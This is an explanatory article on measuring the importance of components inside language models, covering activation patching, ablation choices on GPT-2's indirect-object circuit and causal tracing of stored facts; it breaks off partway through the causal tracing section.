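# Measuring how important a model's internal features are by intervening on them

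## What it means to measure the importance of a model's internal part

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers study which internal parts carry which information and how the rest of the network uses it. The field exists because nobody writes these inner workings by hand. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

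Much interpretability work tries to find out which parts of a network matter for a given behaviour. Researchers usually intervene on one part at a time, changing its value while the network runs and recording how much the output changes. The size of that change is the part's importance score. Researchers rank the parts of a model by these scores and base claims about its mechanisms on them. The procedure involves several decisions, and two careful people who decide differently can get opposite results for the same part of the same model.

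### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Virtually all modern language models are transformers. The most common kind learns by predicting the next word (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

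In each layer, attention heads first move information between token positions, so that the vector for the last word can include information about a name that came earlier. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Both steps add their output to the existing vector rather than overwriting it. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum of what the layers have contributed so far, which researchers call the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still commonly study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

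After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

A component is any internal part of a model that a researcher can change on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer's output, or a direction in activation space. An activation is the value a component has for a particular input. A feature is a direction or learned unit that researchers interpret as representing one property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular.

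### Why information inside a model may go unused

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly relied on probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property. According to Barez and colleagues, probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain.

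But because the probe is separate from the model, a good probe shows only that activations correlate with a property. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that this leaves open whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. The information may be there by coincidence, or the probe may be responding to something else that varies with the property. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), probes scored above 50 per cent even on representations that lacked the concept's own feature, as long as a correlated feature was present, and their accuracy rose with the correlation.

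To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove the property from the model's representations and measure how its predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and found that a high probe score did not guarantee a large drop in performance after the removal. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four conditions for a complete test: the activations contain the property; the model performs worse without it; the drop is larger than the drop from removing the same amount of random information; and restoring the property brings performance close to its original level. The third condition matters because nearly any damage to a model's activations will lower its performance.

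In a toy example from the Stanford AI Lab, a small network correctly adds three numbers, and someone conjectures that it starts by adding the first two and stores the partial sum in a hidden state. Given 1, 3 and 5, the network outputs 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, the partial sum should be 9. To test this, we run the network on 1, 3 and 5 again, but overwrite the hidden state with its value from the second run. If the conjecture is right, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. A probe might predict the partial sum equally well from another hidden state, but if replacing that state's value never changes the output, the state plays no causal role.

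### Five choices behind a score

An importance score depends on which component is tested, what value replaces its original one, which inputs are used, how the output is measured, and how the results are averaged. The score is a definite claim about the model only when all five are specified.

The formula is short. Let x be the clean input, the prompt under study, and let x′ be a counterfactual input, a matched prompt that differs in the property of interest. Let c(x) be the value of component c on input x, and let m(x) be the output metric. Write m(x; c ← c(x′)) for the metric when the model runs on x but a researcher overwrites c with the value it took on x′. The effect of the intervention is

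I(c) = m(x; c ← c(x′)) − m(x).

This is activation patching as *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts three passes through the model: one on each input, and a third with the overwritten value. If the metric measures success at the task, a negative result means the patch hurt performance, so the component was helping.

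A component can be as large as a whole layer's output or as small as a single neuron at a single token position. The choice determines how detailed the answer is and largely determines how much compute the experiment takes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion of these single-neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. In their practical guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise starting with coarse components, such as the residual stream at a given layer, and then moving to finer ones.

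A researcher can replace a component's value with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input, and the three can give quite different scores. Replacing a value so that it no longer carries information about the clean input is generally called ablation. In most situations, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a value from another input, partly because it tends to push the model less far from the states it normally occupies. It also lets the researcher choose which information to disturb. To complete "The Colosseum is in", for example, a model has to represent that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component disturbs all of this at once. Patching in its value from "The Louvre is in" disturbs only what depends on the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence disturbs what depends on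 the language.

Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, so its results depend on which prompts are chosen. If a researcher replaces "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of", the experiment may locate components that handle the two politicians. It will miss components that detect that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs, even though they may be indispensable. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend trying a range of counterfactual prompts, with narrow changes for exploring and wide ones for confirming a proposed mechanism. To confirm a mechanism, a researcher patches everything outside it at once and checks that the behaviour survives.

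A component's measured importance can depend on how its effects are averaged across prompts. Suppose a head raises the metric by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest. Its average effect is 0, although the average size of its effect is 2. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, which would give this head an importance of 0. When they estimate contributions with less compute, they take absolute values before averaging so that opposite effects do not cancel.

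### Total, direct and indirect effects

The theory behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause affects an outcome. Judea Pearl's 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* gave the definitions for nonlinear systems. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The total effect is the full change in the disease from giving the drug. The indirect effect is the change when patients don't get the drug but each takes the aspirin they would have taken with it. The direct effect is the change when patients get the drug but each takes only the aspirin they would have taken without it.

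Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so this comparison is mostly unworkable with people. It is easy with a neural network, which can be run twice. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses this to study gender bias in GPT-2. In its worked example, the model follows "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1 per cent of the time and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 93.

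The indirect effect through one neuron is measured by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it takes on "man". Apart from the proportional scale, this is the patching formula, so a patching effect is an indirect effect, the part of the input's influence that passes through the patched component. On Winobias, a set of sentences that tests for gender bias in how models interpret pronouns, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

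Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect in linear systems. In general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from the new input back to the old. In a nonlinear system, the direct effects of a change and its reversal can differ in size. Vig and colleagues nevertheless found that the direct and indirect effects approximately summed to the total, which they called surprising. Their prompts may explain this result. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the discrepancy shrinks as the two inputs produce more similar activations, and the inputs in the Winobias experiment differ by one pronoun.

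The term "direct effect" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In Pearl's usage, it is the part of the input's effect that bypasses the mediator. Researchers who study transformers often use the term for the part of a component's effect that reaches the output without passing through later components. The residual stream gives every head and every MLP this direct route, because whatever they add stays in the sum until the end. The rest of the component's effect passes through later layers, which take the sum as input and change their outputs in response.

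### Two directions of patching

The formula above puts a counterfactual value into a clean run. Researchers call this noising. The experiment also works the other way round. In denoising, the model runs on the counterfactual input and the researcher restores one component to its clean value:

D(c) = m(x′; c ← c(x)) − m(x′).

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They say it is underrated that the two tests are not symmetric. A circuit with two components, A and B, shows why. Let both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run.

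| Output | Clean run | Clean run, A noised | Counterfactual run | Counterfactual run, A denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the output is A OR B, noising either part alone has no effect because the other keeps the output at 1, but denoising either part alone fully restores it. If the output is A AND B, noising either part alone changes the output to 0, but denoising either part alone has no effect because the other is still at 0. Noising and denoising agree only when the parts' effects add.

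A researcher who only noises could thus conclude that neither half of an OR circuit matters. Philosophers of causation have long known this problem. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, recall the case of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it anyway, so by the noising test her throw made no difference. The problem matters in practice because most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. A circuit here is the set of components and connections proposed as the mechanism for a task. They prove that noising recovers AND circuits completely but not OR circuits, and that denoising does the opposite. They therefore run both, and assign connections found only by noising to ANDs and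 those found only by denoising to ORs.

A high denoising score shows that a part is sufficient to restore the answer, but such parts tend to be only a cross-section of the mechanism, a place through which everything has to pass. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. With random words as the counterfactual prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word vectors. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already contains the results of all the earlier steps, so restoring it restores the answer.

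The gap between the two directions has an exact expression. Reverse the sign of the noising effect, so that a helpful component scores positively in both directions. Then, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows, noising effect = denoising effect + J, where

J = m(x) − m(x′; c ← c(x)) − m(x; c ← c(x′)) + m(x′).

J is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. In the OR circuit it equals −1, in the AND circuit +1, and in the sum 0. (The literature's names for these quantities do not line up. Vaidyanathan and Arbour's team follow a later convention that calls the noising quantity the natural indirect effect and the denoising quantity the pure indirect effect; Pearl's own indirect effect corresponds to the second.)

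The size of J depends on the task. For GPT-2 small, the same study ranks all heads by each method and compares the rankings. On subject–verb agreement, where the counterfactual prompt only switches one word between singular and plural, the rank correlation is 0.996. The indirect object identification (IOI) task asks the model to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". With counterfactual prompts in which no name repeats, the correlation is 0.509, and it falls to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, numbering from zero, has the highest denoising score of all 144 heads on this task, 2.58 logits, but its noising score is only 0.29. Both scores are correct, but a paper that reported only one would give a very different impression of the head depending on which it chose.

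### Logits against probabilities

The metric can distort a comparison even when the other four choices are beyond reproach. Take a prompt with two competing answers, and let d be the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If no other token has any appreciable probability, the right answer's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Now suppose a component always adds 2 to d. If d starts at −4, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12, a gain of 10 percentage points. If d starts at 0, it rises from 0.50 to 0.88, a gain of 38 points. The component adds the same amount to d in both cases, but a score based on probabilities makes it look almost four times as important in the second.

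Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because a component can readily add a fixed amount to it. The final residual stream vector is a sum of contributions, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that vector. By contrast, how much a component changes a probability depends on what the other components have done. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a mechanism that favours names over other words.

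The logit difference rises equally whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. This can mislead in a denoising experiment, because the counterfactual run usually starts with a high probability on the wrong answer, and a patch that just breaks the model will lower that probability and look like a partial success. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

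Accuracy and other all-or-nothing metrics are worse for exploration, because a component that supplies a third of the effect needed to cross the threshold may get no credit. Heimersheim and Nanda compare metrics in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer jumps near layer 15 and shows no other change. Near layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly, while the probability jumps sharply and then levels off. Someone looking only at the probability would conclude that one layer is decisive, even though the logit difference builds up gradually. Metrics take little compute compared with the runs themselves, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

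### Estimating every effect at once

Patching needs a separate run for every component, which is out of the question when components number in the billions. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a gradient. The gradient of the metric with respect to a component gives the rate at which the metric changes as the component's value starts to move. Multiply it by the distance the patch would move that value, and the result is a first-order estimate of the patching effect:

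Î(c) = (c(x′) − c(x)) · ∇m, with the gradient ∇m taken at c(x).

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute this estimate for every component on a pair of prompts. The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly with the component's activation, and becomes less accurate the more the relationship curves.

The gradient estimate is badly wrong when the response is flat at the starting point. An attention head uses softmax to divide its attention among tokens. With two tokens, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score minus the other's. Suppose s is 8 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. The weight then falls from 0.9997 to 0.5, a drop of about 0.5. But the curve is almost level at s = 8, with a slope of about 0.0003, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.0003 × 8, or less than 0.003.

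Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B, an open research model. Many of the components with large true effects but low estimated ranks were the vectors that set attention weights. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. They also found that the estimate can miss a component when its direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, because a small error in either can reduce the estimate to almost nothing.

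The remaining error varies widely. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with true patching effects for the five most influential components in each of fourteen pairings of model and task. The average error, as a share of the range of true effects, ran from 7 per cent for Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task to 69 per cent for Pythia-410M on factual recall. In GPT-2 on the IOI task, a head that ranked 7th by actual patching ranked 27th by the estimate, which was less than a quarter of the true effect. The paper attributes most of the error to curvature in the network downstream of the component. If δ is the change in activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the leading error term is ½ δᵀHδ, which one further backward pass can compute. Adding this term to the estimate cut the error on GPT-2's IOI task from 18 to 12 per cent, and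 making the correction in five smaller steps cut it to 3 per cent. Integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the gradient at points between the two activations, did about as well on that task.

Kramár and colleagues rank every component by the estimate, then patch those at the top of the list. This identifies components that the gradient overrates, but it misses those whose estimates are close to zero because the model's output is flat around the starting point. To put a limit on what they might have missed, they also patch random subsets of the components they didn't select.

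## Removing a component in six ways: the indirect object task in GPT-2 small

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model has to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the name that isn't repeated, in this case "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. The paper describes in fair detail what each head does, which makes the task useful for studying what it means to run a model without one of its heads.

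### How the circuit finds the name

The circuit finds all the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads supply the same signal, using the output of heads that record each token's predecessor. At the end of the prompt, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the repeated subject) use this signal to reduce the name movers' attention to "John". The three name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

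Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the output. At each step they used path patching to find the heads that feed the ones they had already identified. Path patching is a form of activation patching that sends the changed value only along chosen connections. They also checked what the heads do. When they gave a name mover the vector for a single name, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

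Two other groups of heads make the circuit harder to summarise. The two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, so patching them raises the logit difference. The eight backup name movers do not normally move the name to the output, but they start doing so when a researcher disables the name movers. Disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent.

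### Six replacement values

Removing a head from a transformer means replacing its output with another vector, because the later layers were trained to work with a sum that includes every head's output. There are six common choices for this vector.

| Ablation | What replaces the component's value on prompt x | Does it depend on x? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No |
| Mean | The component's average over the task's prompts | No |
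| Resample | Its value on another task prompt, drawn at random | No |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a counterfactual prompt built from x | Yes |
| Counterfactual-mean | Its average over counterfactual prompts | No |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average | No |

Zero ablation is the easiest to program. Wang and colleagues tried it and got noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this point by splitting a head's output into an average μ and a deviation δ(x) that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

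Mean and resample ablation both draw on ordinary prompts, but they can give different results in a nonlinear network. Mean ablation inserts an average activation, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, whereas resample ablation inserts many real activations in turn and averages their effects. The average may also be a vector that the head never produces on any prompt.

For their counterfactual prompts, Wang and colleagues swapped in three unrelated names. "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sam gave an apple to" has the same grammar as the original but no single right answer. They then replaced a component's output with its average over such prompts, which is counterfactual-mean ablation. They didn't average over IOI prompts because every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the signal from a head that detects repetition would survive the averaging. That signal is absent from the three-name prompts.

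### Deletion and spoofing

The six replacements give six scores for the same head, so we need a way to choose among them. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) start from the view that an importance score should be based on how well the model could have done on the task, at best, without the component.

They define "how well" as how closely the altered model reproduces the original model's predictions. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. "Without" means that the replacement value carries no information about the prompt. They call an ablation total if its replacement value is statistically independent of the prompt in this way. The ablation loss gap is the average KL divergence that results. Counterfactual ablation is the only one of the six that is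 not total, because a counterfactual prompt usually shares most of its words with the original.

The qualifier "at best" is needed because an ablation can do two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the rest of the model depended on. Spoofing inserts false information through the replacement value. This information may lead the model to treat the prompt as a different one, or it may clash with what the untouched components carry, so that later layers receive a combination that never came up in training.

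Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half, and the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. The inserted value is a normal output of the component, but it is wrong for this input.

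*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warned that setting a direction to zero can raise the loss so much that the direction seems to hold important information, even if replacing it with a more typical constant would do little harm. One remedy is dropout, which zeroes random parts of a network throughout training so that later layers learn to treat 0 as "no information". But retraining with dropout changes the model under study. It also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to tell what any one of them does.

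### The best constant

A small example shows how much of the loss can come from spoofing. A component outputs 10 + s, where s is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. The model outputs that value unchanged, and the loss is the squared error against the original output. Zero ablation is off by 11 on half the prompts and by 9 on the rest, for a loss of (121 + 81)/2 = 101. Resampling gives the right value half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, for a loss of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Mean ablation inserts 10, which is always off by 1, for a loss of 1.

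No constant does better than the mean here. For any constant a, the average loss is

g(a) = ½(11 − a)² + ½(9 − a)² = 1 + (a − 10)².

Every total ablation has a loss of at least 1 because it removes the information about s. The rest of the loss comes from spoofing, which accounts for 100 of the 101 for zero ablation and half of the loss for resampling.

Optimal ablation applies the same idea to a real model. Let M(x) be the model's predictions on prompt x, and M(x; c ← a) its predictions when the constant a replaces component c. Then

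g(a) = E[ KL( M(x) ‖ M(x; c ← a) ) ],

where E is the average over the task's prompts, and the optimal constant a* is the one that makes g(a) smallest.

Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap. Suppose that the replacement is a random value A, independent of the prompt. Among the cases in which A happens to equal some particular a, the prompts are still a fair sample of the task, so the average loss in those cases is g(a). The overall gap is therefore the average of g(A) over all the values that A can take. An average cannot be lower than the lowest value that goes into it, so

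g(a*) ≤ E[g(A)].

Any excess over g(a*) must be spoofing, because a* does less damage while carrying no more information about the prompt. But g(a*) can also include some spoofing, because every possible constant may mislead the model a little if the component always carries strong and exact information.

The proof assumes independence, so it does not cover counterfactual ablation. In the small example, a counterfactual that always flips s gives a loss of 4, and one that leaves s unchanged gives a loss of 0.

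The optimal constant equaled the mean because the loss was squared error and the output was a linear function of the component. Language models are highly nonlinear, so there is no formula for a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. If the search stops short of the minimum, the gap they report is somewhat too high.

### Six scores for the same components

They applied all six ablations to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs on the IOI task.

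| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual-mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The proof guarantees that optimal ablation has a smaller gap than the other total ablations, but it doesn't guarantee a difference this large. For the median component, about eight ninths of the zero-ablation gap is spoofing. But only 26 of the 144 heads are in the circuit, so the median component probably does little for the task, in which case the percentages mostly reflect the harm each ablation does when applied to components that matter little.

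The correlations matter more for ranking components. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as perhaps the best of the earlier measures, because the shared words keep the inserted value consistent with its surroundings. Optimal ablation comes closest to its ranking and needs no counterfactual prompts. This agreement is limited support for optimal ablation, because counterfactual ablation is also imperfect and the two measures give gaps of very different sizes. The average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal one, but for at least half the components the ratio is no more than about 1.1, so nearly all the excess must come from the remaining components. Name movers are obvious candidates, because patching them from a prompt about Alice, Tom and Sam may push the model towards names that do not occur in the original sentence.

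### Circuits found with each ablation

Li and Janson used optimal ablation to search for circuits as well as to locate stored facts. They describe GPT-2 small as a graph of 32,491 edges, each of which carries one component's output to another. They look for a small set of edges that keeps the loss gap low when all the others are ablated. Their search method, uniform gradient sampling, gives every edge a probability of being in the circuit. At each step, it keeps or ablates most edges at random according to these probabilities. For the rest, it blends the original value with the replacement, and the gradient with respect to the blend indicates whether the edge is worth keeping. Nearly all the probabilities end up close to 0 or 1. With optimal ablation, the search tunes the replacement constants at the same time.

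The search outperformed earlier ones under every type of ablation tested. With counterfactual ablation, it found an IOI circuit of 385 edges with a loss gap of 0.220. ACDC, an older method that tries removing edges one by one, needed about twice as many edges for a comparable gap.

The choice of ablation also affected how well a small circuit could perform. At 1,000 edges, the loss gap with optimal ablation was 32 per cent lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent lower than with mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than with resampling. Constants tuned to limit the damage should beat means and random draws, although Li and Janson put them at a disadvantage by using the same constant at every token position. The comparison with counterfactual ablation is more informative. Optimal ablation deletes at least as much information, so if it still does less damage, the counterfactual values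 must be inserting more false information.

Li and Janson's other argument compares the circuit that Wang's team worked out by hand with circuits found automatically. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuit of the same size has a gap only 29 per cent lower than the hand-built circuit's. Under the other ablations, automatically found circuits with fewer edges have gaps 84 to 85 per cent lower. Li and Janson reason that the hand-built circuit arguably contains the important parts, so its poor results under those ablations are probably due to spoofing from the parts outside it. This is plausible, but it depends on the hand-built circuit being right. Wang and colleagues found that removing some sets of heads had very different effects on the circuit and the full model, with a difference of up to 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

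### Zero and mean ablation in newer models

GPT-2 is an unusually bad model for zero ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from zero and mean ablation on grammar tests in seven model families. The correlation between the two sets of drops was 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, 0.766 in Gemma, and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the average activation is close to zero, so the two ablations insert nearly the same value. In GPT-2, the average is often far from zero.

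Other results on Llama fit this pattern. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the score by 40.6 per cent with zero ablation and 36.3 per cent with mean ablation. Zero ablation is still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it by default, but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check.

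Counterfactual values can still give quite different results from means. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1 per cent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the highest scores for language tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points with counterfactual values and by 6.2 with means. The effects between language and other domains were below one point under both methods, so both support the claim that these neurons specialise in language, but they give different estimates of how much the model depends on them. The choice of replacement value can also change which method of finding components looks best. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods do well when the test patches in counterfactual values but not nearly as well when it inserts zeros.

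### Whether the smallest gap is the right one

Optimal ablation answers Li and Janson's question, but other questions are reasonable too. In the small example, the component supplies the 10, but optimal ablation restores it and counts only the loss of s. That is correct for measuring what information about the prompt the component passes to the rest of the model. If the plan is to delete the component to make the network smaller, the relevant figure is 101, from zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation for a roughly similar purpose. It treats a large drop after completely removing a set of heads as evidence that the model needs them, not as a faithful estimate of their role in the mechanism.

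The phrase "best performance" can also mislead, because Li and Janson score the altered model against the original model's predictions, not the correct answers. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found small sets of heads whose removal improves benchmark results in three families of models. Such heads have negative importance when the model is scored against correct answers, but positive importance when it is scored against its original output, since removing them changes what the model does. The same is true of the negative name movers. Scoring against the original output seems better for explaining a model, because a mechanism that makes the model worse is still part of how it works, but it would be the wrong choice for improving the model.

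A more serious difficulty is that a constant can hide the model's real dependence on a component, because the constant can encode anything that stays the same across the task's prompts. If nine prompts in ten had a singular subject, a constant that encoded "singular" would do little harm, and a component that detects grammatical number would look unimportant. In the IOI task, the constant can still encode that some name occurs twice, information that Wang's team wanted to remove by averaging over three-name prompts. The table suggests that this mattered little for single components, at least with averages. The gap was 0.0405 with means from IOI prompts and 0.0412 with means from three-name prompts. It could matter a great deal on a task with less variety.

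A constant can stand in for missing information, but it can also bring out behaviour that the model hardly shows without it. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream regardless of the input. The vectors held no information about any particular problem, yet they raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 1 per cent to 70 per cent. Retraining the whole model gave 76 per cent. A fitted ablation constant might likewise switch on a mechanism that the intact model does not use for the task.

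Li and Janson concede the possibility, but doubt that a model would keep many idle mechanisms capable of a complex task. They tested it by fitting constants around random IOI circuits of 400 to 500 edges. The average loss was 2.723, compared with 0.176 for a circuit found by their search. They fitted the constants for only 200 batches instead of 10,000, but in a smaller sample, further training improved the random circuits little. So the constants cannot make just any small part of GPT-2 small perform the task. The test is weaker evidence about a circuit that is nearly right, where a well-chosen constant might supply the one thing missing.

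A fitted constant may be off-distribution, because gradient descent can choose a value that the component never takes. Li and Janson reply that almost every intervention creates a combination of activations that the model never produces, since one can nearly work out a neuron's value from its neighbours in the same layer. They care instead about whether the new value gives later layers false information. This criterion is sensible, but the loss alone can't show whether a constant meets it. The loss could be low because the constant is neutral, or because it compensates for the missing component in some unnatural way.

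### What a counterfactual prompt adds

A hand-built counterfactual can remove a fact that never varies within the task, such as the repetition of a name, without changing the grammar. It can also be used to test what a head represents. If a head carries the identity of the answer, patching in its value from a prompt where the answer is "John" should move the output towards "John" in particular. This shift counts as spoofing by Li and Janson's standard, but it is what the experiment is meant to detect, and a constant chosen to have as little effect as possible cannot produce it.

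The drawback is that the result again depends on the choice of prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name in an IOI prompt with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which differs from producing the right name.

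Suitable prompts may also be hard to find, because patching works position by position and the two prompts need to line up. "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" do not line up, because "not" shifts every word after it. Li and Janson also cite prompts with directions in a different order and prompts with misspelled words. They expect the problem to grow as researchers move from templates to ordinary text, where a constant that works at any position would be much easier to use.

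So far, optimal constants have not done better in practice than counterfactual values or means. Mueller and colleagues used edge attribution patching, the gradient estimate applied to connections, to find IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. They scored each circuit by how far its behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes. The distance was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. They had fitted the constants separately, using a different loss, because learning them together with the circuit would have taken too much compute. Optimal ablation was too slow to use on larger models.

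The scoring also favoured counterfactual values, because the benchmark uses them to ablate everything outside a circuit. Mueller and colleagues avoided this bias in one comparison, which used a small model they had trained to perform the IOI task with a known circuit. They measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73.

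## Causal tracing of facts and the test of editing them

GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where the model stores such facts. They first located the fact by patching activations, then changed the weights at that location so that the model gave a different answer. They took the successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place. Later work cast doubt on how precisely they had located the fact and on whether a successful edit is evidence of where a fact is stored.

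### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing is a form of denoising that uses random noise in place of a counterfactual prompt. It takes three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt, and the researchers record its state at every token and layer, along with the probability of the correct answer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, so the model loses much of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
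3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but overwrite the state at one token and one layer with its clean value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The researchers repeat the restoration run for every token and layer. A state's indirect effect is the probability of the correct answer in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The states with large indirect effects formed two groups. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The effect there peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single state recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

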